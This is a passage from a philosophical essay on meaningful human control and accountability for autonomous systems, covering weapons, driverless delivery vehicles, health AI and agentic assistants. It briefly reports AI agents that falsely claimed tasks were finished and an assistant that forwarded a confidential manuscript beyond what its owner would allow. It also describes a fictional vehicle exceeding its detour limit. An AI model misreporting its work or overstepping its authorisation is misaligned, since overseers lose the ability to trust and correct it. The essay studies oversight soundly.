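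Suppose a fighter pilot launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything he learns about the target comes from sensors and computers, he may have only seconds to decide, and another computer steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still consider him in control because he uses the readings and his knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. So the problem with the woman at the button is that her pressing doesn't depend on anything that matters, not that she relies on a machine or has too little time.

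That contrast is the best case for making accountability follow the quality of control. We hold people accountable partly because they can respond to reasons, and someone who would have acted the same way whatever the reasons looks more like a part of the weapon than its user. But a loan reviewer who never opens a file also has poor control, and it would be odd if her laziness made her less accountable than a careful colleague. A good version of the view must let us excuse the operator who had 1.5 seconds without excusing the lazy reviewer.

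### Guidance control

Most writers on machines use a version of this view that comes from a theory of ordinary human action. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published the theory in 1998, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted it twenty years later. According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it, meaning that the process that led to the action (the "mechanism") responds to reasons and is her own.

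A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, a person using it would recognise strong reasons to act or not to act and would behave accordingly. An agoraphobic man sees from his window that someone in the street needs help. He recognises the reason to go out but can't make himself do it, so his mechanism fails the second condition. Powerful drugs, brain lesions and coercive threats excuse people in similar ways. The standard must be only "moderate" responsiveness, because a stricter one would excuse anybody who ignored a good reason.

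The other circumstances test the mechanism that was actually at work, and the person needn't have been able to bring them about. This separates guidance control quite sharply from degree of control. Suppose an operator steers a delivery vehicle into a parked motorbike because she dislikes its owner. Unknown to her, a software fault would have steered the vehicle into it anyway if she had turned away. She had no chance of saving the motorbike, so even the modest version of the degree view, on which accountability can't exceed control, seems to imply that she isn't accountable. But she acted from spite, through a mechanism that could respond to reasons (she would have turned the other way if a child had been sitting on the motorbike), and most people would blame her. A defender of the degree view can fairly reply that she did control whether she hit it on purpose, but the defender is then no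 longer measuring her control over what happened to the motorbike.

The condition that the mechanism be the person's own rules out brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and similar manipulation. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are somebody else's. To make a mechanism her own, a person has to see, on the basis of her evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He knows that he is relying on a random method, so he has to answer for the result. The loan reviewer who tossed a coin is likewise accountable because she chose to use it.

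Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven move from people to machines by treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They draw on philosophers who think that the mind extends into tools and surroundings. Their argument probably doesn't require a machine such as a delivery van to be part of anyone's mind, which is doubtful. A company that lets software choose when to brake has chosen a way of deciding, much as the man with the coin did. We can ask whether that way of deciding responds to reasons, which becomes the tracking condition, and whether anyone has made it their own, which becomes the tracing condition.

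### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. You are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. You go to make coffee, come back to see Federer serving for the match, and switch off, sure he has won. But it had started to rain, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final between the same two players. Federer later won this year's final too. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know he had won, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

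A system that reports whether children are present at a military target has to do better than that. It must satisfy two conditionals:

1. If children were present, the system would report that they were.
2. If children were not present, the system would not report that they were.

These conditionals are counterfactual, meaning they concern what would happen in circumstances that may not be actual. A system can give the right answer today and still fail the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also apply the test to reasons. To pass, a system must be one that would not attack if the relevant people had good reason to call the attack off, and that would change its behaviour again if their reasons changed back.

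At dusk the delivery vehicle fails the first kind of conditional, because it doesn't reliably brake when a bicycle is there. It satisfies the second, because it doesn't brake when there is no bicycle. A vehicle that braked every two seconds would satisfy the first and fail the second.

Their clearest example is a program that seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. But it had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood on snow and the huskies did not.

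| Animal | Background | Program's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky | Grass | Husky | Yes |
| Husky | Snow | Wolf | No |
| Wolf | Grass | Husky | No |

Suppose a test set has 49 photographs of each of the first two kinds and one of each of the others. The program gets 98% of them right. At a kennel in winter, where every husky stands on snow, it gets every husky wrong. It doesn't satisfy the conditional "if this were a husky, the program would not answer 'wolf'", which has to hold across many backgrounds. A tester can check this only by varying the background while keeping the animal the same.

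Tracking adds a judgement about what is relevant, which a success rate can't supply, so this case isn't merely a low degree of control in a badly chosen set of circumstances. Shepherd's rate of success would expose the program if someone included enough huskies on snow, but that person would first have to see that snow has nothing to do with being a wolf.

Tracking does not have to be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work with probabilities and say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They expect a robot in a hospital to respond to signs of distress more reliably than one in a shop.

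### Whose reasons count

Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but they needn't be the operator's. A system can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator, if it responds well enough to the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or other people further removed from its use. For example, a driverless car may be designed so that it won't exceed the speed limit for an impatient passenger. The passenger has less control than he would like, but the car responds to reasons that a public authority has written into traffic law.

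A practical advantage of this is that tracking can be improved in many ways. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car which can't deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful human control on roads where separate lanes keep cyclists out of its path. The delivery company could similarly have improved tracking by stopping its runs before dusk, without changing the software.

A commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, because an unlawful attack will give her an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this weapon satisfies tracking, since it responds to her reasons and to the battlefield features she wants it to respond to. They conclude that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be good but doesn't guarantee it. Their view seems right about the commander, who should plainly answer for the attack, but it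 is harder to reconcile with a definition that refers to the relevant *moral* reasons, and critics have raised this problem.

### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to respond to reasons when it happens. We still hold him responsible because we trace the crash back to his choice to drink, which he made while sober and knowing that he would drive. If somebody had slipped a drug into his tea, we would hold that person responsible instead.

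On the quality view, the lazy reviewer is accountable because she could respond to reasons when she decided not to open the file, even though she can't respond to facts in a file she hasn't opened. The woman with the light bulb is in a similar position if she knew what the button did when she took the job. If someone told her that it rang a bell in the kitchen, that person is responsible instead.

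With machines, the earlier choice often belongs to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system that can react within a split second in an emergency. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and is then locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the neglected check. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and they didn't do theirs, the responsibility traces back to them. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly hard.

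Their tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

It matters that the same person must meet both conditions. Suppose the developer's engineers know the software misses bicycles at dusk but assume the deployer will take care of safety. The deployer's managers accept that safety is their job but have never seen the tests and believe the software detects everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation with programmers and military commanders. They call it a responsibility gap, even though the group as a whole has the necessary knowledge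 and sense of duty.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a formal duty would do little here unless the managers also learned what the software can do. They see tracing mainly as a way to ensure that somebody is able and willing to prevent the harm, and only secondarily as a way to find someone to blame. The phrase "in a position to understand" is rather generous to their view and hard on the managers, because it probably covers people who could have asked for the test results and didn't. Whether there is a gap at all therefore depends on how easy it would have been to ask.

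### From yes or no to more and less

Later work treated tracking and tracing as matters of degree, rather than as conditions that a system either meets or doesn't. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) summarises a four-year project by engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft. It uses a "proximity scale of reasons" that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had devised earlier. Proximal reasons, at one end of the scale, are simple and close in time and place to what the machine does. An example is a driver's wish to brake now. Distal reasons, at the other end, are more remote and more general, such as the driver's aim of arriving safely or society's aim of fewer road deaths.

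The quality of control comes in degrees because a vehicle can respond to more or fewer of these reasons, and more or less closely. A car that brakes whenever the driver presses the pedal responds to one proximal reason. If it also brakes when she has fallen asleep, it responds to her distal aim of getting home alive as well, and may give her better control even though she is doing less.

Reasons at different distances can conflict. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest for resolving these conflicts. The vehicle should respond to the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a driver, Lucy, wants to take the wheel, and the vehicle lets her. A few minutes later, she fails to slow down for an obstruction. Her wish to drive now conflicts with the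 more distal reason of safety, so the vehicle takes back control.

The rule gives the right result for Lucy, but only because the more distal reason is also the more important one. The delivery company's aim of keeping wages down is more distal than the operator's wish to brake for a cyclist, so a vehicle that followed the rule with only those two reasons would keep going. It would brake if we added a still more distal reason, such as society's interest in safe streets. But whoever adds that reason does so because they already think a cyclist matters more than wages, not because the reason is more distal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that it is a normative question which reasons a system should track, and that reasonable people may disagree about it.

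For tracing, the Delft group uses a table of scores. Assessors rate each person on a six-point scale for four things: operational control, involvement, understanding of the system and awareness of their own responsibility. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the procedure, the assessors take the highest score that anyone gets for each item and then work down the list, never letting the running score rise above an earlier one. With invented scores for the delivery company, it looks like this:

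| | Operator | Managers | Engineers | Highest | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Involvement | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Awareness of responsibility | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The company scores 5 out of 6, even though the engineers who understand the software feel no responsibility for it and the managers who feel responsible don't understand it. This is a gap under the original tracing condition, but the score doesn't show it because each row can take its highest figure from a different person. It would be safer to take each person's lowest score (2 for the operator, 2 for the managers and 1 for the engineers) and then use the highest of these. This gives 2, which is closer to the truth.

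Santoni de Sio and colleagues don't specify how much control of this kind makes someone responsible, or how much that person is responsible for. They leave that to further philosophical, cultural and social considerations. So the quality view, like the degree view, provides a way to compare how much control people have, but no way to work out how much blame follows from it.

### Lists for people who build and use machines

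Engineers and officers can't easily apply a phrase like "respond to the relevant reasons", so several writers have listed more specific conditions. Horowitz and Scharre name three essential components of meaningful human control over weapons. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that control over its use is effective.

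Unlike Article 36, Horowitz and Scharre leave accountability off their list, so the list isn't circular. They treat accountability as a result of people making informed decisions with enough information.

Horowitz and Scharre also require less human control than some campaigners do. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that opposes autonomous weapons, asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting an attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and that a stone could not be stopped once launched. They argue that a standard almost no past weapon meets cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomous ones. They point out that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles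 by themselves, under human supervision, and that these have caused little controversy.

This is a good objection to the word "full" but a weaker defence of present practice. Militaries may have accepted some weapons over which nobody had good-quality control. Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots, as a real example of the accountability gap that worries people. If a weapon in service can produce that gap, being in service doesn't show that a weapon meets the standard.

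Amoroso and Tamburrini start from what the human is for. According to Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, they give the human three roles:

- As a "fail-safe actor", she stops a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack.
- As an "accountability attractor", she meets the conditions under which a court could hold her responsible.
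- As a "moral agency enactor", she makes sure that a moral agent, and not a device, takes the decisions over life and death.

A person can fill one of these roles without filling the others. Someone who watches a missile shield may be an excellent fail-safe actor, for example, and someone who signs every order without reading it may bear a great deal of accountability but prevent nothing. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want rules that set the kind of control according to what a weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Such rules might allow supervision with a veto for a weapon that only shoots at missiles in a well-understood setting, but require a person to choose the targets if the weapon searches for them among civilians. Horowitz and Scharre's list is shorter and easier to apply to different cases, but it does not specify when a veto is enough.

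Both lists are mostly about the person nearest the weapon. Calvert thinks this is too narrow. He criticises the legal scholar Kwik's framework for autonomous weapons because the operator is the only human in it, although many others influence such a weapon from further away. Calvert's own principles are meant for any autonomous system, and his framework divides a system into parts and links them to people at different distances from the technology. In driving, for instance, regulators and designers can change the rules and the software, while drivers improve their control through training and experience. On this approach, the assessment should include the delivery company's managers and the developer's engineers from the start.

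Even with such lists, people may use the concept carelessly. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 health-related publications that mention meaningful human control. The most common condition was tracing (17 mentions), followed by informedness (13), mostly in connection with patients' consent, and tracking (12). But 28 of the publications discussed the concept in no more than two paragraphs, and 124 of the 168 coded passages gave no purpose for it. The review concludes that health does not yet have a robust concept of meaningful human control.

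Medicine also makes it harder to decide whose reasons should count. The reviewers found clinicians named as the people in control 25 times and patients only 5 times. A surgical robot that copies every movement of the surgeon's hands tracks the surgeon's reasons very closely, but those are the wrong person's reasons if the patient would have refused the operation. All of the lists would be of little use if people couldn't do what they require, and experiments can test whether supervisors do so in practice.

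### Reasons people have and reasons they ought to have

The delivery company's managers gave each operator twelve vehicles to save money. Philosophers call this a motivating reason, a consideration that someone acts on. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against acting, whether or not anyone notices it, and the danger to cyclists was one. The fleet responded very well to the managers' motivating reasons and badly to their normative ones, so whether it satisfied the tracking condition depends on which kind of reason counts. Many writers on meaningful human control don't say which they mean. Santoni de Sio and colleagues count intentions, goals and plans as reasons, which suggests the motivating kind.

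The philosopher Veluwenkamp, whose argument Kozlovski discusses, thinks that control requires responding to normative reasons. The argument goes back to guidance control. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons when he goes to find a certain man because he wants the drug and believes the man will sell it to him. But he can't respond to the good reasons for stopping, which is why we excuse him. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would have it, and the theory would no longer distinguish him from anyone else.

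Kozlovski answers with the case of another addict, a gambler who tells his driverless car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. There is every normative reason not to go, but Kozlovski thinks it seems wrong for the car to refuse. He thinks it would be sensible, though, for the car to refuse an owner who wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. One remedy, from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, is to set explicit moral limits on what the system considers. The car would keep off lawns except in emergencies and would not assess anyone's choice of destination. Veluwenkamp could also reply that people have a normative reason to let others run their own lives, and that a car which drives the gambler to the casino is responding to that reason. I think this reply can handle the gambler's case, but it makes "normative reason" so broad that designers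 will still have to settle each case themselves.

The case of the commander who uses an unlawful weapon is a bigger problem. If tracking concerns normative reasons, her weapon fails the tracking condition and is outside meaningful human control. If meaningful human control is also necessary for responsibility, she isn't responsible for her own war crime, which is absurd. If tracking instead concerns motivating reasons, she is responsible, but tracking is no longer linked to guidance control.

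Normative reasons also don't identify particular people. The danger to a cyclist is a reason for the operator to want the vehicle to brake, and equally for the engineers, the managers and a road-safety campaigner in another country who has never heard of the company. A vehicle that braked for every bicycle would respond to a reason they all have, but nobody would infer that the campaigner controls it. If all moral reasons are shared in this way, as classical utilitarians think, tracking can never show who is responsible.

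Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is to stop asking it to. Tracking would then describe how the system ought to behave, and tracing alone would determine who answers for it. This deals with the commander, because her choice of weapon traces back to someone who understood it and could have responded to the reasons against it. It deals with the campaigner too, who played no part in designing or deploying the vehicle. It is a considerable change to the view, however. Accountability would follow the quality of people's understanding and choices, and the responsiveness of the machine would matter only as something they should have looked after. (How far the instructions that people give a machine in advance carry their intentions into what it does is a separate matter.)

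### When reasons don't settle what to do

Even if a system tracked every normative reason, those reasons might not settle what it should do. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would decide the matter, and for most people it wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common. In his military example, an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages might negotiate or punish, and has to weigh justice against speed and deterrence against reconciliation. One could build a system that gives each consideration a number and adds them up, but the numbers wouldn't measure anything real.

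This is a difficulty for tracking, which assumes that there is a right response for the system to give. It also affects tracing. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one patient instead of another, and the doctor follows the recommendation. When the second patient's family asks why, the doctor can say that the first patient was younger. But the second had been ill for longer and had children, and the reasons as a whole didn't favour either patient. The doctor's answer explains why the choice was acceptable, but not why the other patient was chosen over their father.

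Kozlovski mentions several possible solutions. The system could detect such cases and hand them to a person, although if they are as common as he thinks, it would have to do so very often. Designers could pick one precise version of a vague standard and apply it. Or a person could commit to one of the options and so create a new reason for choosing it, an idea he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. He leaves the question of whether any of these would work to future research.

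The objection matters little for many machines, because their decisions, such as whether to brake for a cyclist, involve no deep uncertainty. Where there is deep uncertainty, tracking could require only that the system never choose an option that the reasons rule out, and that it would stop choosing an option if the reasons came to rule it out. Kozlovski accepts that for blame it may be enough to know that a decision didn't rest on bad reasons. Giving the organ to either patient would pass, unless the patient was chosen because their surname came first in the alphabet.

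The weaker requirement has a problem when one system makes very many decisions. If one doctor favours younger patients in close cases, another may favour older ones. But if every hospital used a system that favoured younger patients, older patients would lose nearly all the close cases. Each decision would be acceptable on its own, but together they would amount to a policy. Someone who knew they were choosing that policy could answer for it, as the man with the coin answers for his coin, but an engineer who thought she was only setting a default might not be able to.

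## The view that accountability follows intention

The case of a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon is awkward for the quality view but much easier if accountability follows intention. She intended the attack and used the weapon to carry it out, so she is accountable for it.

The intention view also easily explains who is accountable for a letter bomb. Once the sender has posted it, he can't get it back, and he doesn't know which day his victim will open it. Several postal workers and a sorting machine handle it before it explodes. Nobody thinks this makes him less accountable for the killing. On the intention view, the person whose will a machine carries out is likewise accountable for what it does, even if that person can no longer stop it.

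Intention is a better way to single out particular people than causes or reasons are. Even the customer was among the causes of the collision, and even the foreign campaigner had a reason to want the vehicle to brake, but a particular act carries out the plans of few people. The view also fits how people judge the seriousness of wrongs. A driver who runs over a neighbour's cat on purpose has done something worse than one who hits it by accident at the same speed, even though the cat dies in both cases.

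Accountability may even be simpler to assign for machines than for people. A man who hires a killer shares responsibility for the murder with the killer, who could have refused, but a machine without a will of its own bears no responsibility. Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only for machines that act on their own ends, so anyone who denies that machines have ends can close it, at least for outcomes that somebody intended.

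### Extending a will and handing it over

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends a version of this view for weapons. In one example, an office thermostat estimates how warm its owner feels. When he puts on a thick sweater, it cools the room, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes cold rooms dangerous. The thermostat doesn't respond to the owner's moral reason to keep the room warm, but Wood holds that the owner still controlled it and simply forgot about his colleague. According to Wood, international law doesn't require weapons to respond to moral reasons, because that is a job for the people who use them.

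People set limits on a weapon before it is used. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. A person can be in the policy loop without being in the firing loop at all.

Some limits on a weapon are physical. A weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away. Other limits restrict where and how long the weapon can operate, such as a boundary on the map and an automatic shutdown after an hour. Others restrict what it can strike, by setting which sensor readings count as a target, the confidence score the software must reach, and which markings rule out a strike.

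Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its user should therefore keep it away from building sites and farmland, or release it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks may be out. Each limit rules out some unwanted outcomes, until most of those left are ones the user wants. If she wants every armoured vehicle in one map square destroyed, and releases a weapon that can do it, then on Wood's view she has willed each strike, even though she never saw the vehicles.

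Roorda argues for control through planning, and Wood adds that planning counts because the weapon extends the planner's will. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning after release, assumes that the people involved act in good faith, and does not claim that militaries ought to use such weapons.

Wood contrasts these "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones, to which a person hands over the decision. The typical case is software that recommends targets to an analyst. The analyst may have to approve every strike, but the recommendation comes first and shapes her thinking, and people often trust such software more than themselves. If she simply defers to it, Wood says, she has stopped acting as a moral agent. So an attack may reflect the will of a person in the loop less than that of a person off the loop who planned it. Douer and Meyer reached a similar conclusion by measuring how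 much a person changes the result, whereas Wood looks at how the person came to choose.

Wood considers the objection that recommendation software extends the will of the senior officer who sets it up, since that officer also picks aims and parameters and leaves the rest to others. Wood replies that a weapon's user has to think through the whole engagement before release, whereas the software produces a recommendation before any human starts to think about the particular target. This is probably true of typical cases. But an officer who releases a weapon on the manufacturer's default settings has thought through very little, and an analyst who writes down what would make a target legitimate before she looks at the screen has handed over less of her judgement than most. Wood accepts that design and training can keep decision-support software from taking over people's judgement. It therefore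 seems better to apply the distinction to occasions of use than to kinds of product.

The delivery vehicle carried out the intentions of the managers, who had chosen its streets, its hours and the number of vehicles per operator. The operator was overseeing a plan that others had made, so she is easier to excuse on the intention view than on either of the other views.

### Directives and command

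Writing down a weapon's limits makes them easier to check. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for machines that people can't supervise because they act too fast, too slowly or out of contact. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient states what treatment she wants for when she can no longer decide. The control directive would describe what the machine can do and where it is vulnerable, the terrain and weather in which it works, the missions the commander authorises, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also separate the functions for which the manufacturer is accountable from the behaviour for which the commander is accountable.

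Before signing, the commander would rehearse in a simulation whose speed is adjusted to suit her. Engineers would slow down the simulation of a cyber-defence system so that she could follow each decision, and speed up the simulation of a long underwater patrol so that she stayed awake.

Devitt requires the commander not only to sign but also to be free from coercion and manipulation, know the relevant facts and be capable of the task. Just as a patient's consent is defective if her doctors withheld something important, a commander who received only the facts that suited somebody's agenda hasn't properly authorised what follows. Devitt calls a sane and well-meaning soldier a "cooked apple" if his part in a decision system has shrunk until he lacks the autonomy, awareness and capability that responsibility requires, and the delivery company's operator was in that position for about a second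 and a half.

Devitt acknowledges that the model has a weakness. There is a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to produce the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life and few conversations go deep enough to cover what then happens. She hopes that machines will be easier, since people can restrict what machines do and the machines won't reconsider the agreement. But much of the trouble in hospitals comes from situations that nobody described in advance, and battlefields are hardly more predictable.

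A commander's directive also differs morally from a patient's, because it concerns other people, who haven't agreed to it, rather than the signer's own body. Devitt points out that commanders take risks too, because they may be held responsible or suffer lasting distress over what their machines do. Those risks give commanders a reason to take the directive seriously, but not the authority a patient has over her own body. This difference may not matter much for accountability, because a directive can show whose attack it was without showing that the attack was right.

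Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's phrase for a different idea. They would give the machine a purpose, rather than list well-bounded actions for a range of scenarios as Devitt would. They would replace "control" with "command", because they think "control" implies constant supervision, which wastes the speed of autonomous machines and fails when an enemy cuts communications. Their model is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates work out the rest, using what armies call "disciplined initiative".

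They illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation. Dust slows the vehicle down, but this adds only 2–3%, so it doesn't have to ask. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the shortest acceptable detour adds 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. A later message reaches the commander partway through the detour, and the commander notes that the vehicle has exceeded its limit and approves.

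Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working as it should. Whether the commander intended the detour is less clear. The approval came after the vehicle had turned off, so it can't be what made the turn intentional on the commander's part. Suppose the later message had also failed and the soldier had died on the detour. An accuser would argue that the commander intended the detour, having said that the soldier must reach surgery. The commander's lawyer would reply that the commander had also said long detours needed reporting.

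Officers reduce this problem among themselves through shared training and a good sense of what the commander would want. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines, and suggest giving the machine constraints and preferences that reflect the legal, ethical and doctrinal factors behind the commander's decisions. They also allow a machine to split its mission into parts and pass them to other machines, which can leave many steps between the commander's instruction and the outcome.

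A detailed directive states fairly exactly what its author meant, but only for the situations she thought of. A statement of purpose covers other situations too, but leaves it uncertain how much of the result she meant. Devitt herself mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

### An agenda for an AI agent

Civilians have the same difficulty with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long series of steps. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each one, she might as well answer them herself, and if she only looks at totals, she will find problems after they have done their damage. They propose that she should set a "normative agenda" in advance, with four kinds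 of content:

- Purposes say what the agent is to pursue and which purpose wins in a conflict. For the secretary, one might be to keep routine correspondence moving.
- Authorisation boundaries say what it may and may not do, such as which files it may send and to whom.
- Considerations are the values and commitments that should guide it where no rule settles the matter, such as her duty to supervise students.
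- Escalation triggers say when it must stop and ask, for example when it is very uncertain or much is at stake.

Many items in an agent's agenda have exceptions that nobody can list. The agent may turn down unsolicited requests from journalists, but perhaps not when the journalist is an old collaborator. Engineers also have to train the agent to respond to the agenda and build barriers in case it doesn't. Baum and colleagues cite a test of working agents that catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as finished when it wasn't. If no available mechanism can make an agent follow its agenda, they say, people should wait to deploy it.

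In their example, the secretary agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, either a taken slot or a minor topic. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript about half a dozen times, with some reason each time, until the confidential work has circulated more widely than she would have allowed. She intended neither pattern, yet every step was consistent with her instructions.

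Baum and colleagues want her to inspect such patterns and revise the agenda repeatedly. In doing so, she discovers what she cared about but had never written down. This seems realistic, but it raises a difficulty for the view that accountability follows intention. If people discover part of what they intended only when a machine violates it, they themselves judge, after the harm, what they had intended.

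Roles help with this. A supervisor owes her students time whether or not she thinks of it, so that commitment belongs in the agenda by default, and her colleagues can remind her of it. Roles also help with the foreign campaigner, who shares everyone's reason to protect cyclists but holds no position at the delivery company. On this account, the system tracks reasons that people have because of their positions. But a role brings duties that its holder may not want, so Baum and colleagues now rely partly on what a person owes rather than on what she wills.

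### Four relations between a person and an outcome

A dispatcher at the delivery company types "get the parcels there by six". Traffic is heavy, so the vehicle leaves the road and drives along a cycle lane. A cyclist swerves to avoid it, falls and breaks her wrist. The vehicle's log would look identical in all of these cases:

| The injury was | What the dispatcher wanted and knew |
|---|---|
| Aimed at | She hates the cycling club that uses the lane. She knows that late vehicles go down it, and chose the deadline so that riders would get hurt. |
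| Known to be certain | She wants only the parcels delivered. She knows that the vehicle can't make it by six without using the lane, which is so crowded at that hour that somebody is sure to fall. |
| Foreseen as a risk | She knows that late vehicles sometimes use the lane and that someone could get hurt, and hopes that this one won't. |
| Not foreseen | She has no idea that the vehicle can leave the road. |

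In every case the dispatcher intends the parcels to arrive, but she intends the injury only when she aims at it. One test is whether her plan would have failed if every cyclist had stayed upright. It would have failed for the dispatcher who hates the club, while the one who merely knew that somebody would fall would have been relieved.

Most people would still blame her severely, because she accepted the injury in order to deliver parcels on time. When the dispatcher foresees only a risk, how much we blame her depends largely on how large the risk was and why she took it. A risk that might be justified to deliver blood to a hospital isn't justified to deliver slippers. Wood describes a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that there might be civilians inside. He foresees only a risk, as does someone who releases the anti-tank weapon at night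 knowing that there might be bulldozers about. If she knew that bulldozers were working in the target area and that the weapon would hit them, she would know that the harm was certain. Wood counts the weapon as an extension of its user's will even when she knows that it might hit a bulldozer. That seems right about whose act it is, but it leaves out a difference that matters a great deal to how much we blame her.

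A dispatcher who didn't foresee the injury might have been careless, if the manual described the behaviour and she never opened it. Or she might have read everything, only for the developer to change the software that afternoon without telling anyone. These two dispatchers intended exactly the same thing, so their intentions can't explain why we blame only one of them. (How much of this list counts as intent matters in trials for war crimes.)

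The vehicle acts on the words and the settings, whatever the dispatcher's motive. A dispatcher who wanted the cyclists hurt can say afterwards that she was only thinking of the parcels, and nothing in the instruction will show otherwise. A detailed directive or agenda would have left more evidence of her intention. Some people may prefer a vague instruction for that reason, and experimenters have tested this possibility.

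### The gunman in the dark room

It seems that people can be blamed for what they intentionally bring about even when they have very little control over it. *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* records a 2021 discussion of Shepherd's later book. In it, Frost, Paul and Shepherd argue over Kim Frost's example of a would-be murderer with late-stage Parkinson's disease, who fires blindly and spasmodically into a dark room where he hopes his victim is. By Shepherd's measure, he has hardly any control over whether he hits anyone, since he would nearly always fail if he tried again. But Frost says that if he kills his victim, it is first-degree murder.

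Frost takes the case to show that an action can be intentional without a substantial degree of control. Shepherd replies that moral judgements shouldn't guide a theory of intentional action, and that people may be almost as responsible for some behaviour that isn't strictly intentional as they would be if it were. So they disagree more about what "intentional" means than about how responsible the gunman is. If he is fully accountable for the death, accountability isn't proportional to control over the outcome.

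A defender of the degree view can say that the gunman, like the reckless directors, fully controlled his own act, and that shooting at someone is already very wrong. This reply works less well for the gunman than for the directors. If two such gunmen fire and only one hits, both have done everything they could to kill, but only one is accountable for a death. A defender of the intention view can at least say that this gunman intended the death he caused, though luck still decides which of the two has killed someone.

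The gunman did need some control. If a tremor in his hand had fired the gun while he was still making up his mind, it would be much harder to call the death a murder. Someone who intends a death can be accountable for it even if his weapon is unreliable, but he has to act on that intention. The same goes for machines. If a man releases a cheap drone that has a one in a hundred chance of finding his enemy, and it does find him, the man can't defend himself by saying the drone was unreliable.

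### Matching an intention by luck

The tremor case resembles a famous example from Donald Davidson. A climber wants to let go of the rope that holds another man. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, and the man falls. His desire caused him to let go, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation, and they have had trouble specifying the kind of causation that intentional action requires.

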